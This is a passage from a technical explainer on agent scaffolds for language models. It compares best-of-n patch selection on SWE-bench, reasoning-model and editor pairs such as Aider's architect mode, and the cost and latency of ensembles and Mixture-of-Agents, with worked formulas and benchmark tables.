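On software tasks, developers more often run the agent several times and choose among the finished results. SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for such tasks, consists of real problems reported in open-source projects. The agent changes the code to fix each problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In *How Trae Achieves 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified*, Gao (2025) reports that single runs of ByteDance's coding agent solved between 60.6% and 62.8% of the problems. Choosing among five parallel runs raised this to 68.2%, a gain of 5 to 8 percentage points, but took at least five times as much work.

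More attempts help only if the selector can still pick a good one from the larger set. ByteDance found that when a model picked one of the patches, accuracy was highest with five or six candidates. With eight or nine, it was lower than with three or four, although the chance that a correct patch was present kept rising. *Trae Agent* (2025) found the same pattern with two earlier selection methods. With ten candidates, a perfect selector would have improved on a random pick by an average of 20.8%, but the two methods gained only 3.2% and 1.1% on average. The paper argues that a single prompt is not enough to judge a patch, because the patch's effects may depend on code in several other files.

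*Trae Agent* therefore gives the selector more information. It generates patches in parallel at a high temperature, removes those that differ only in details such as spacing or comments, and runs regression tests, which check that features that worked before still work. On average, about 40% of the patches were redundant or wrong. A second agent examines the remaining patches by reading the relevant code and running new tests that it generates, and a majority vote over its judgements decides the final patch. The system beat the earlier methods in every setting, by 5.8% to 14.6%, and kept improving as the number of candidates grew. It scored 75.2% on SWE-bench Verified, first place at the time.

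*CodeMonkeys* also combines parallel attempts with tests. In each attempt, the model writes a test script along with its patch and revises both after running them. The system then narrows down the patches by voting with the model-written tests and makes the final selection in a further multi-step run. It solved 57.7% of the problems. Triframe's raters cannot use test results like these because they score each command before it runs.

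### When each method suits the task

A calculation shows how the length of a task affects the choice. If an agent that writes one command at a time gets 95% of steps right and never recovers from an error, it completes a 30-step task 21.5% of the time. The nine calls that Triframe probably makes per step would pay for nine separate runs, if all calls cost the same. The chance that at least one of those runs succeeds is

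1 − (1 − 0.215)⁹ = 88.6%

If a test reliably identifies a successful run, this is also the accuracy of the final result. To match it, Triframe would have to raise the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99.6%. Over 100 steps, however, a single run succeeds only 0.6% of the time, and nine runs have a 5.2% chance of at least one success. Triframe could match that by raising the accuracy of each step to 97.1%. Choosing among actions at every step therefore becomes more attractive as tasks get longer, provided the model can recognise better commands before they run.

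Choosing at every step is also better when the user has no good test for picking out a successful run. If the user had to pick one of the nine runs at random, the 30-step task would still succeed only 21.5% of the time, and even a small improvement at each step would raise the success rate above that.

Real agents can recover from many errors, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that METR's time horizons include such recoveries. The calculation applies best to errors that the agent will not notice or cannot undo. An agent that sees an error message and corrects its command loses only a little time, possibly less than it would have spent rating six alternatives beforehand.

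Irreversible actions are a stronger reason to compare commands before running one. Running a task five times requires five copies of everything the agent can change, which is easy with a code repository but impossible when the agent emails real customers. In one METR task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code used up most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results. A rater that read the script first might have caught this, but a model that overlooks a mistake when writing a command may overlook it again when scoring one.

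A scaffold can also take extra samples only at the steps where they matter most. *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (2025) describes a coding system that concentrates its search on critical decision points and uses trained scorers and code execution to drop weak candidates. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the system solved 46% of the software problems in its test. An agent could similarly write a single command to read a file, but compare several before it deletes data or submits its work.

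## Why can pairing a reasoning model with an instruction-following model help?

An agent that chooses the right action still fails if it writes the command in a form that the scaffold cannot run. Early reasoning models learned mostly from mathematics and programming problems, so they might write commands badly even when they choose the right action. In the pairs discussed here, a reasoning model finds the solution, and an instruction-following model puts it into the exact form required, such as a tool call, a file edit or a reply of fixed length. The hypothesis is that dividing the work this way, as in a plan-and-execute pair, lets each model do what it is better at.

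Suppose the reasoning model finds the right solution with probability s and then writes it in the required form with probability f. Its partner gets the form right with probability g and leaves the solution itself unchanged with probability t. The reasoning model succeeds alone with probability s·f and the pair succeeds with probability s·g·t, so the pair does better when

g·t > f

If g is 98% and t is 95%, the product is 93%. The pair beats a reasoning model that gets the form right 80% of the time, but loses to one that gets it right 95% of the time. The reasoning model may also solve more problems when it doesn't have to handle the form, which the formula leaves out.

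### Problems with tools

METR had used special scaffolds for o1-preview and o1 because those models seemed to struggle with tools. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* reports that R1 sometimes returned no function call, or several, when the prompt asked for exactly one. It sometimes wrote a call in its chain of thought and then made up the result. It also recovered poorly from its own mistakes. R1 did not support function calling at the time, so METR had it write commands in marked blocks of text and executed only the first block.

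R1 succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts slightly over 35 minutes, compared with slightly under 33 minutes for DeepSeek-V3, released less than a month earlier. Yet R1 led V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, where the model writes a complete program, but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified and 3 on Aider's polyglot benchmark, where it has to change existing files. This pattern fits the hypothesis, although software tasks also differ from programming puzzles in other ways, such as the amount of code the model has to read. METR suspected that some basic training for agent work would improve R1 considerably.

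METR paired R1 with V3 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. R1 was the main agent and V3 gave feedback. METR chose this pairing to save time, because the runs had a time limit and a slow reasoning model wasn't much help with the easier job of giving feedback. METR didn't report a run with R1 in both roles, so we can't tell whether V3 made the results better or worse.

### Does reasoning make models worse at following instructions?

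Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, introduced MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three extra requirements that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or without commas. They tested 23 reasoning models, and even the best, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on only 50.71% of the problems. All but two of the models also solved fewer problems when the prompt included the requirements. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, the share of problems solved fell from 71.2% to 54.1%.

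The main comparison didn't include a general-purpose instruction-following model, so these scores alone can't show that reasoning is the cause. The training experiments are better evidence. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model complied with all the requirements 15.95% of the time. Training it on another model's long chains of thought and then with reinforcement learning raised its average mathematics score from 13.6% to 32.8% but lowered its compliance to 7.62%. Reinforcement learning alone lowered compliance to 10.48%. Adding a small reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer brought compliance back up to 14.52%, but the model then improved less at mathematics.

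Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the requirements and the answer. To test this, they repeated the requirements at the end of the chain. Qwen3-32B then met all the requirements on 59.29% of problems, up from 43.81%, but its mathematics score fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A separate editing call would also put the requirements close to the answer, without disturbing the reasoning.

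They did not test such a pair, but their figures give an idea of how good the editor would have to be. Qwen3-32B solved 72.62% of the problems without extra requirements. With the requirements, it gave correct and fully compliant answers to at most 43.81% when working alone. A pair would beat that if the editor made more than 60% of the correct solutions compliant without changing the result. If the requirement were repeated at the end of the single model's reasoning chain, the editor might need to do this for up to 82% of them.

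A second study, *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found that the effect was much smaller in stronger models. It used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with simple requirements such as a minimum number of words. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%.

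The researchers also read the answers and found that, after reasoning, models often focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. They then measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Models gave less weight to the words stating the requirements when they wrote an answer after a chain of thought. However, reasoning sometimes helped with structure, including valid JSON, a data format that many tool calls use. A model that exceeds a word limit after reasoning may therefore still write valid tool calls.

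### Aider's architect and editor

The best-known use of such a pair is in Aider, Paul Gauthier's open-source coding assistant. Aider changes a user's files automatically, so the model has to write its edits in a format Aider can apply. In architect mode, one model (the architect) reads the request and describes a solution without having to follow that format. A second model (the editor) then turns the description into formatted edits.

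One exercise in Aider's benchmark is to compute the lowest price for a basket of books from a five-part series. Each book costs $8, and larger sets of different titles get larger discounts. A simple program would divide eight books into a set of five and a set of three, for $51.60, but two sets of four cost only $51.20. The architect has to identify this exception, and the editor then has to put a rule for this case in the right place in the file without damaging the code around it.

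According to the GitHub user ruvnet's (2024) summary of Aider's September 2024 announcement, the motivation for the method was that o1-preview reasoned very well but often had trouble formatting edits properly. With o1-preview as architect and a DeepSeek model as editor, Aider solved 85% of the exercises in its benchmark, a record at the time.

Aider later moved to a harder benchmark called polyglot, which has 225 exercises in six programming languages, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. A model that fails an exercise sees the test results and gets a second attempt. The score is the share of exercises solved within two attempts. Simon Willison published the leading results and their total costs on 25 February 2025, just after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores for R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each working alone, come from Wizwand's *Code Editing on Aider-Polyglot*.

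| System | Exercises solved | Cost of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 32,000 thinking tokens | 64.9% | $36.83 |
| R1 as architect, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as editor | 64.0% | $13.29 |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 61.7% | $186.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 60.4% | $17.72 |
| R1 alone | 53.3% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 45.3% | – |

The pair solved two fewer exercises than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, at 36% of the cost. It solved five more than o1, at about one-fourteenth of the cost. It also beat each of its models alone by a wide margin, although the margins in the table are probably too large because the solo scores come from different runs. Aider's own run of R1 scored about 57%, which would reduce the pair's lead over R1 from 11 points to 7.

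### Three explanations

The two models might have complementary skills. Splitting the job into two steps might help whichever models do them. Or the pair might look good mainly because R1's tokens were cheap. To separate these explanations, let S(a) be the score of model a working alone, and S(a, e) the score with a as architect and e as editor. The pair's gain over the architect alone is then

S(a, e) − S(a) = [S(a, a) − S(a)] + [S(a, e) − S(a, a)]

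The first bracket measures the effect of splitting the task, because the same model does both steps, and the second measures the effect of changing the editor. The second could be positive just because e is the better model overall, so evidence of complementary skills also requires S(a, e) to be higher than S(e, e). Price doesn't affect any of these scores. To isolate the effect of price, an experimenter would count each model's tokens and recalculate the bill as if both models charged the same rate.

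In Aider's early results, models also improved when paired with themselves, according to ruvnet and to PromptLayer's *Aider architect mode*, which cites Aider. This supports the idea that splitting the work itself helps. An August 2024 experiment by Gauthier suggests one reason. He asked instruction-following models to return code either as Markdown text or inside JSON. As Willison reports, JSON lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 60.5% to 54.1% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's from 60.6% to 51.1%, though one version of GPT-4o lost only 0.4 points. A demanding output format can thus interfere with problem solving even in models tuned to follow instructions, and an architect doesn't have to produce one.

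*When Thinking Fails* offers similar evidence from having the same model review its reasoning and draft answer. This review raised DeepSeek-V3's IFEval score with a chain of thought from 84.3% to 88.3%, above the 85.2% it scored without a chain of thought. However, the smallest Llama model's score fell from 40.7% to 34.9%.

A second step also gives the model more tokens, and a chain of thought may provide much of the same benefit. In their January 2026 evaluation of multi-agent methods, Li and colleagues had one 7-billion-parameter model, Pangu-7B, write a plan and then carry it out. With the model's reasoning mode off, this raised its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 84.2% to 92.7%. A single call with reasoning on scored 95.7%. On GSM-Hard, a harder version of the GSM8K word problems, planning first raised the score by 1.7 points with reasoning off and lowered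 it by 1.4 points with reasoning on. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, planning first lowered the score by 7.5 points. Splitting the task can therefore lower scores, and it seems to help less when the model already reasons before answering.

The most direct evidence for complementary skills is that R1 did better with Sonnet as editor than with itself in both roles, when only the editor differed. A full test would also need Sonnet's score in both roles, but Sonnet alone scored well below R1, so general ability is unlikely to explain why it was the better editor. Its advantage must involve something more specific to editing than following simple instructions, since the two models were only about three points apart on IFEval (86.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83.3% for R1).

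Sonnet helped some reasoning models more than others. The pair of o1 and Sonnet scored lower than the pair of R1 and Sonnet, even though o1 on its own was much stronger than R1 on its own. Perhaps o1 already wrote good edits, so adding an editor helped little.

Low token prices probably account for most of the saving compared with o1, but they can't explain a higher score. The cost comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to interpret because the published totals don't separate the number of tokens from their price.

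### Testing one role at a time

Swapping reasoning and instruction-following models in a single role should show whether they have different strengths. Li and colleagues did this with three models of about 7 billion parameters and kept the rest of each system fixed. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-following model; a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs; and Pangu-7B, which can reason or answer directly.

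| Model | Planner (GSM-Hard) | Reviser (HumanEval) | Aggregator (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.1% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| R1-trained Qwen 7B | 67.9% | 86.6% | 92.6% |
| Pangu-7B | 68.7% | 92.1% | 91.4% |

The R1-trained model scored slightly lower as a planner than the instruction-following one, although the hypothesis predicts that a reasoning model would plan better. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. It may also be small because another model carried out every plan, and a good plan can't make up for that model's arithmetic errors.

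The choice of model mattered much more for revision, where each model criticised and rewrote the same first solutions. The R1-trained model ended with 12 more correct programs out of 164 than the instruction-following model, and Pangu-7B with 21 more. Revising a program involves solving the problem again, so reasoning ability should help at this stage.

These results can't be used to rank the roles, because each role was tested on a different benchmark. In this test, the aggregator only had to return the most frequent answer, which all three models could do. In the original MoA experiments, where the aggregator had to write a merged reply, scores differed by about 20 points between models. The evaluation also didn't separately test the executor, the role where an instruction-following model is supposed to have the advantage.

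### Pairs of newer models

A later pair on Aider's leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4.1 as editor, fixed the formatting but did not improve the score. Steel.dev's *Aider*, a copy of the leaderboard updated in June 2026, also lists how often Aider could apply a system's edits without a retry.

| System | Exercises solved | Well-formed edits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 88.0% | 91.6% | $29.08 |
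| GPT-5, low effort | 81.3% | 86.7% | $10.37 |
| o3, high effort | 81.3% | 94.7% | $21.23 |
| o3 (high effort) with GPT-4.1 as editor | 78.2% | 100% | $17.55 |
| o3, default effort | 76.9% | 93.8% | $13.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning mode | 74.2% | 97.3% | $1.30 |

With GPT-4.1 as editor, every edit was well formed, but the pair solved seven fewer of the 225 exercises than o3 alone. That difference could be chance. If it is real, GPT-4.1 must have spoiled some of o3's correct solutions. By the formula at the start of the section, the share spoiled was roughly 4% if o3 alone lost no exercises to badly formed edits because it could retry, and roughly 9% if every such edit meant a failed exercise. The pair cost 17% less, so it was still a reasonable choice for someone who cared more about price.

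GPT-5 still made formatting errors, and more often than o3, but it solved more exercises than any pair. Its share of well-formed edits rose with reasoning effort, from 86.7% at low to 88.4% at medium and 91.6% at high, the opposite of what the MathIF results would suggest. At high effort, a perfect editor could help with at most the 8.4% of exercises that had a badly formed edit, and GPT-5 probably solved many of those anyway after a retry.

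DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a single model released later in 2025, scored 10 points higher than the R1 and Sonnet pair at about one-tenth of the cost. GPT-5, from August 2025, still has the highest score on the leaderboard, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Starace's GAIA test used newer models, but the same model was both planner and executor, so the test measured only the effect of splitting the task.

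Developers still use the split, but increasingly to save money. The coding agent gptme has adopted it, and *The Architect/Editor Split*, a post on the project blog timetobuildbob, recommends a strong model for the plan and a small, cheap one for the edits. The post argues that strong reasoning models are worse at reproducing the exact lines an edit has to match, but gives no measurements. Anthropic's Claude Code has also divided its work by price. In one benchmark run, the small Haiku model produced about 30% of the steps and the larger Opus 4.5 produced the rest. For a new pair, the most informative baseline is the stronger model doing both jobs, because a cheap editor saves money only if it doesn't spoil too many good plans.

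## What does an ensemble cost in money and in waiting time?

An ensemble of six drafts costs more than six times as much as a single call, because the aggregator also has to read every draft and write the answer. The user waits much less than six times as long, because the drafts run in parallel. Both figures can be calculated from a few token counts and prices.

### The bill for one question

Suppose n proposers each read a prompt of p tokens and write a draft of d tokens, and the final answer has f tokens. Let a be the price of an input token and b the price of an output token. The drafts cost n(p·a + d·b). The aggregator reads the prompt and all the drafts and then writes the answer, which costs (p + n·d)·a + f·b. Together, ignoring the short aggregation instruction, they cost

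C = (n + 1)·p·a + n·d·(a + b) + f·b

The user pays for each draft twice, once as output and once as input. With six drafts of 2,000 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a final answer of 2,000 tokens, and prices of $2 and $10 per million input and output tokens, the bill is:

| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, read seven times | 7,000 | $0.014 |
| Six drafts, written | 12,000 | $0.120 |
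| Six drafts, read by the aggregator | 12,000 | $0.024 |
| Final answer, written | 2,000 | $0.020 |
| Total | 33,000 | $0.178 |

One ordinary call costs $0.002 for the prompt and $0.020 for the answer, or $0.022, so the ensemble costs about 8.1 times as much. If the final answer is as long as a draft, the ratio is

C / C₁ = (n + 1) + n·d·a / (p·a + d·b)

where C₁ is the cost of one call. With output tokens five times as expensive as input tokens, six drafts and a merge always cost between 7 and 8.2 times as much as one call. The lower figure applies to very long prompts and the higher one to very short prompts.

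The same $0.178 buys one chain of (C − p·a)/b = 17,600 tokens. The ensemble writes only 14,000 because part of the money pays for rereading. Experiments that match the number of generated tokens therefore allow the single run about a fifth fewer tokens than equal spending would. Replacing the aggregator with a majority vote saves $0.046, slightly more than the price of two drafts, so the same money would pay for a vote over eight drafts.

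Extra layers are expensive. In a three-layer MoA, each of the six models in the middle layer takes all six drafts as input, so that layer costs 6 × $0.046 = $0.276, more than the whole two-layer ensemble. The total rises to $0.454, about 21 times the price of one call.

### The wait

Let v be the number of tokens a model writes per second, and w the delay before a call starts writing. A single call that writes L tokens takes w + L/v seconds. If all the drafts start together, a two-layer ensemble takes

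T = 2w + (d_max + f)/v

where d_max is the length of the longest draft. The number of drafts has no direct effect on T, although a larger set usually has a longer longest draft. At 100 tokens per second, with equal drafts and a negligible w, the options compare as follows. The long chain in the table consists of 15,600 tokens of reasoning and a 2,000-token answer.

| Option | Cost | Full answer | First word of the answer |
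|---|---|---|---|
| One call | $0.022 | 20 s | at once |
| Two-layer ensemble | $0.178 | 40 s | 20 s |
| Three-layer ensemble | $0.454 | 60 s | 40 s |
| One long chain | $0.178 | 176 s | 156 s |

The ensemble takes twice as long as one ordinary call but less than a quarter as long as a chain that costs the same. Speed is its clearest advantage over longer reasoning. However, a single run often stops well before 17,600 tokens, and then it costs less and finishes sooner than the table shows.

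The last column matters most in a chat, where users start reading while the model is still writing. Wang and colleagues list the delay before the first word as a limitation of MoA, since the program can't show any text until the last layer begins. They suggest using fewer layers, because the first merge brings the largest improvement, or merging the answers in chunks so that the first chunk appears earlier.

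### The same sum at current prices

The example uses the prices of two mid-priced models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed the same prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The companies' more expensive models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both cost $8 and $40. With either of them, the ensemble costs $0.712 and one call costs $0.088. Because input and output prices are both four times as high, the ensemble still costs 8.1 times as much as one call, and a single chain that costs as much as the ensemble still has 17,600 tokens.

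The choice between an ensemble of a cheaper model and one call to a stronger model depends on the price level. The $0.178 that pays for six Sol drafts and a merge would also pay for a single Astra call that writes 4,250 tokens, about twice the length of the example's answer. At the same generation speed, that call would take 42.5 seconds, almost the same as the ensemble. A Sol ensemble is therefore worth testing against a single Astra call with a short chain of thought.

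At the low end of the range, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. A six-draft Haiku ensemble costs $0.0089, well under half the price of one Sonnet call. If Sonnet merges the drafts, the total is $0.053, most of it for that one Sonnet call.

Users can also pay for speed directly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model's fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. The $0.712 that a Fable ensemble costs would buy a single fast-mode chain of 8,700 tokens. If the normal speed is 100 tokens per second and fast mode reaches its maximum, the chain would finish in about 35 seconds, compared with 40 for the ensemble. The ensemble would then have no speed advantage on problems that need no more than 8,700 tokens.

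OpenAI charges 30% less for eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% less with an eight-hour window. The discount applies equally to ensembles and single runs, but the aggregator's request can't start until the drafts are finished, so a two-layer ensemble could take up to two full windows, or 16 hours at the larger discount.

### Hidden reasoning

The example assumes that a 2,000-token draft is billed as 2,000 output tokens. With a reasoning model, the bill is usually higher. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which users pay for as output but can't see through the API.

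Suppose every call in the example, including the merge, first writes 10,000 hidden tokens. One call then costs $0.122 and the ensemble costs $0.878, almost five times what the ensemble cost before. The ratio of ensemble cost to single-call cost falls from 8.1 to 7.2 because the aggregator receives only the visible drafts, and reading them is now a small part of the total cost. An aggregator may also need less reasoning than a proposer. In Zhao and colleagues' test, merging took less than a third as many tokens as writing one draft.

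Hidden reasoning also delays the single call's first word. The single call now starts its answer after 100 seconds, and the ensemble after 220.

A limit on output tokens keeps the bill down, but OpenAI warns that a model may reach the limit before it writes anything visible, and that the user still pays for the reasoning. It recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first experimenting. In an ensemble, a limit that is too low can cut off several drafts on the same hard question and leave the aggregator with little to combine.

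### Cached prompts

Providers can store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge much less when a later call starts with exactly the same text. For Sonnet 5.5, storing it costs $2.50 per million tokens and reusing it costs $0.10, compared with $2 for ordinary input. Output prices don't change. In the example, the prompt accounts for only $0.014 of the bill, so caching could save very little even if it were available. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, slightly more than the example's 1,000.

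Caching can substantially reduce an ensemble's cost when the prompt is long. With a 50,000-token prompt, such as part of a code base, and the other lengths unchanged, the Sonnet ensemble costs $0.864 without caching. If the first call stores the prompt and the other six reuse it, the total is $0.319. One uncached call costs $0.120, so caching reduces the ensemble's cost from 7.2 to 2.7 times that of a single call.

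To get this saving, the program can send one draft request, wait for its first token and then send the other five. Spring (2025), a Java software project, notes in its guide to using Claude that a stored prompt becomes available only after the first response begins, so simultaneous requests can't share it. If all six requests try to store the prompt, the user presumably pays the higher storage price for each, and the total rises to about $0.92. Anthropic also lets users store a prompt in advance by requesting zero output tokens.

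The aggregator can reuse the stored prompt only if its own prompt begins with the same text. Together AI's three-layer program puts the instruction and the drafts before the user's question, which would prevent reuse of a long question. Changing the reasoning effort between the drafts and the merge also prevents reuse on Anthropic's models. The default storage time is five minutes from the start of the most recent request that used the prompt, so it can run out while the models are still working on the drafts. The stored material consists of one model's internal calculations, so a mixture of six models would have to process the prompt six times.

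Caching should matter most for agents that compare several actions at every step, since each call rereads a long record of the task.

### The slowest draft

The wait depends on the longest draft rather than the average length, which determines the bill. If draft lengths are spread evenly between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the average is still 2,000, but the longest of six drafts averages about 2,700 tokens, which raises the wait in the example from 40 seconds to 47.

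The difference is larger with long reasoning chains. In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 chains per question from small Qwen3 models on three mathematics competitions. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the chains averaged about 17,200 tokens, but the longest chain for each question averaged 31,900, so a user who waits for all 64 waits nearly twice as long as for a typical chain.

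A mixture of models has the same problem whenever one provider is slow. The program can start merging once five of the six drafts have arrived, although the user still pays for whatever the sixth model has written. On mathematics, leaving out the slowest draft probably reduces accuracy only slightly, since longer chains of reasoning for the same question tend to be less accurate.

### What Mixture-of-Agents cost in 2024

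Wang and colleagues' original MoA paper plotted each system's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 against its average cost per instruction, using prices from 22 May 2024. MoA configurations were on the Pareto front, but GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were not. A system is on the front if no alternative is both cheaper and better. MoA-Lite beat GPT-4 Turbo by about 4 points and was more than twice as cost-effective.

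MoA-Lite makes seven calls per instruction and could match the price of one GPT-4o call only because open models were then so much cheaper per token. The result also depends on a benchmark whose judge seems to favour merged answers. For both reasons, it doesn't show whether an ensemble is good value today, but the gap between Haiku and Sonnet prices shows that several calls to a cheaper model can still match the price of one call to a more expensive model.

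Their estimate of waiting time is weaker. They counted arithmetic operations, counting only those of the largest proposer in each layer because the proposers run in parallel. For GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, they relied on a rumour that it has eight components with 220 billion parameters each. Operation counts also leave out memory transfers, which usually take most of the time.

### Thirty-four configurations at matched cost

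*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues), which appeared at an ACL student workshop in July 2026, makes a more careful comparison. It tests 34 configurations of voting, self-refinement, debate and MoA on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using Llama 3.1 70B, an instruction-following model. It repeats the main comparison on Big-Bench Hard and with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. One model played every role, so the MoA was a Self-MoA.

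They estimated the time each method would need on eight A100 chips. Writing one token takes

t = max( 2P/(N·F), P·s/(B·N·M) )

Here P is the number of parameters, s the bytes used to store each one, N the number of chips, F the operations each chip performs per second, M its memory bandwidth, and B the number of requests it handles together. With the values used, including B = 16 and s = 0.5, the arithmetic takes 0.014 milliseconds and fetching the parameters takes 0.176 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Reading a long prompt takes only about 0.014 milliseconds per token.

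The estimate adds up all the calls, including those that could run in parallel, so it measures total machine time, which is closer to what a user pays than to how long they wait. It also counts an input token as about one-twelfth of an output token, while current prices make it one-fifth. An MoA would therefore look slightly worse in dollars than in the estimate.

These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, with the highest score for voting, debate and MoA:

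| Method | Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 1 call | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| MoA | 3 proposers, 2 layers (4 calls) | 70.1% |
| MoA | 5 proposers, 4 layers (16 calls) | 71.4% |

Most of the configurations on the Pareto front, where better performance requires more computation, were Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) configurations. These often had one more proposer than layers (three proposers with two layers, four with three, and five with four). The largest of them used about 20 times as much computation as a single chain of thought. Voting stopped improving at around ten samples. Self-refinement used more computation than a single chain of thought but performed worse.

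Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is at most three times the cost of one chain. An MoA achieves most of the available gain at about five times the cost. The table supports this, as the four-call MoA gained 5.8 points and the sixteen-call version gained only 1.3 more.

The 95% interval for each score extends about 3 points either way, which is more than MoA's 2.7-point lead over voting. Every method answered the same questions, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the separate intervals imply, and the general pattern held on the second benchmark. But the study included far more MoA configurations than vote sizes, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The exact rule about proposers and layers is especially uncertain. The study also excluded reasoning models, so it doesn't compare MoA with a long chain of thought at the same cost.

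A single call to the 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3%. No configuration of the 8-billion-parameter model, including ensembles, reached 53%, although some used more computation than that call. Wunderlich and colleagues note that storing the parameters at low precision may have reduced the smaller model's performance more than the larger model's.

Another way to save money is to use the small model for only some of the roles. In the MoA with five proposers and four layers, replacing the final aggregator lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%, but saved little because the aggregator makes only one of the 16 calls. Replacing all the proposers, which make the other 15 calls, lowered accuracy to 52.9%. Replacing only two of the five proposers gave 67.5%, while a smaller ensemble of three large proposers in two layers scored 70.1%.

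In the original MoA experiments, the choice of aggregator affected the score more than the choice of proposer. But those models were much closer in ability, and a judge scored their prose. On questions with one right answer, even a good aggregator apparently can't make up for proposers that rarely find that answer.

### Sixteen hours of one model for one hour of another

METR measured how much extra time a weaker agent needs to match a stronger one. It gave DeepSeek-V3 six machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, ran the agent for 30 minutes at a time, and kept the best result. A one-hour budget allowed two runs, and a 16-hour budget allowed 32. With 16 hours, DeepSeek-V3 did roughly as well as o1 did in one hour.

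Repeated runs suit this benchmark unusually well. Wijk, Lin and colleagues explain in *RE-Bench* that each agent gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 chips, and a way to score its own progress. The program can therefore pick the best run without an aggregator or a judge. They also found, with other models, that most solutions failed to improve on the reference solution but a few were very successful. Taking the best of many runs helps most when results vary in this way. METR left out a seventh task because an agent could do well on it through lucky guesses, which would give this method an unfair advantage.

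All 32 runs could in principle happen at once, so the user might wait only half an hour. But each run needs its own machine, and sixteen hours of machine time cost sixteen times as much as one hour, however cheap the model's tokens are. Replacing the stronger agent with the weaker one saves money only if an hour of the weaker agent, including its hardware, costs less than one-sixteenth as much as an hour of the stronger one.

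The factor of 16 is approximate. METR tuned the scaffold and run length separately for each model. It also lists only five DeepSeek-V3 runs per task, so the 16-hour figure may be partly extrapolated.

### Stopping once the drafts agree

Many ensembles keep running after the result is clear. Zheng and colleagues checked each chain's current answer every 500 tokens by adding text that made the model answer immediately. On average, the answer that eventually won the vote first took the lead when the chains had reached 31% of the longest chain's final length.

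Their method, Parallel-Probe, uses these checks to save tokens. After a warm-up period, the program stops all the chains once the leading answer has stayed the same for a set number of checks. It also drops any chain that disagrees with the leading answer several times in a row. Early majorities are often wrong, so without the warm-up, the smallest model's average accuracy on two AIME competitions fell from 25.8% to 23.5%.

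The table compares Parallel-Probe with earlier methods, using Qwen3-8B and averaging over three competitions.

| Method | Accuracy | Sequential tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 64 full chains | 68.6% | 31,900 | 1,100,700 |
| One chain at a time, until the vote is clear | 68.6% | 399,100 | 399,100 |
| Batches of eight, until the vote is clear | 68.6% | 133,900 | 771,500 |
| Stop each chain when its own answer settles | 63.2% | 27,400 | 889,500 |
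| Parallel-Probe | 68.5% | 21,600 | 824,900 |

Sampling one chain at a time saves the most money by cutting token use by 64%, but it makes the user wait more than 12 times as long. Parallel-Probe cuts token use by 25% and waiting time by 32%. It can't save the full 69% that the early lead might suggest, because a lead has to last for a while before the program can treat it as final.

With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the saving came with a drop in average accuracy from 47.0% to 45.1%. Zheng and colleagues simulated the methods on saved chains of thought, so they didn't measure actual waiting times. The checks require adding text to an unfinished chain, which users can't do when a provider hides the reasoning.

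A simpler rule works with any provider if the answers are short enough to compare. The program requests three drafts and returns their answer if all three agree. Otherwise, it requests three more and merges all six. In the worked example, a question costs $0.066 if the first three drafts agree and the full $0.178 if they don't. If they agree on 60% of questions, the average cost is $0.111, a saving of 38%. The average wait falls from 40 seconds to 36, but questions that need all six drafts take 60 seconds.

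### Using the ensemble only on hard questions

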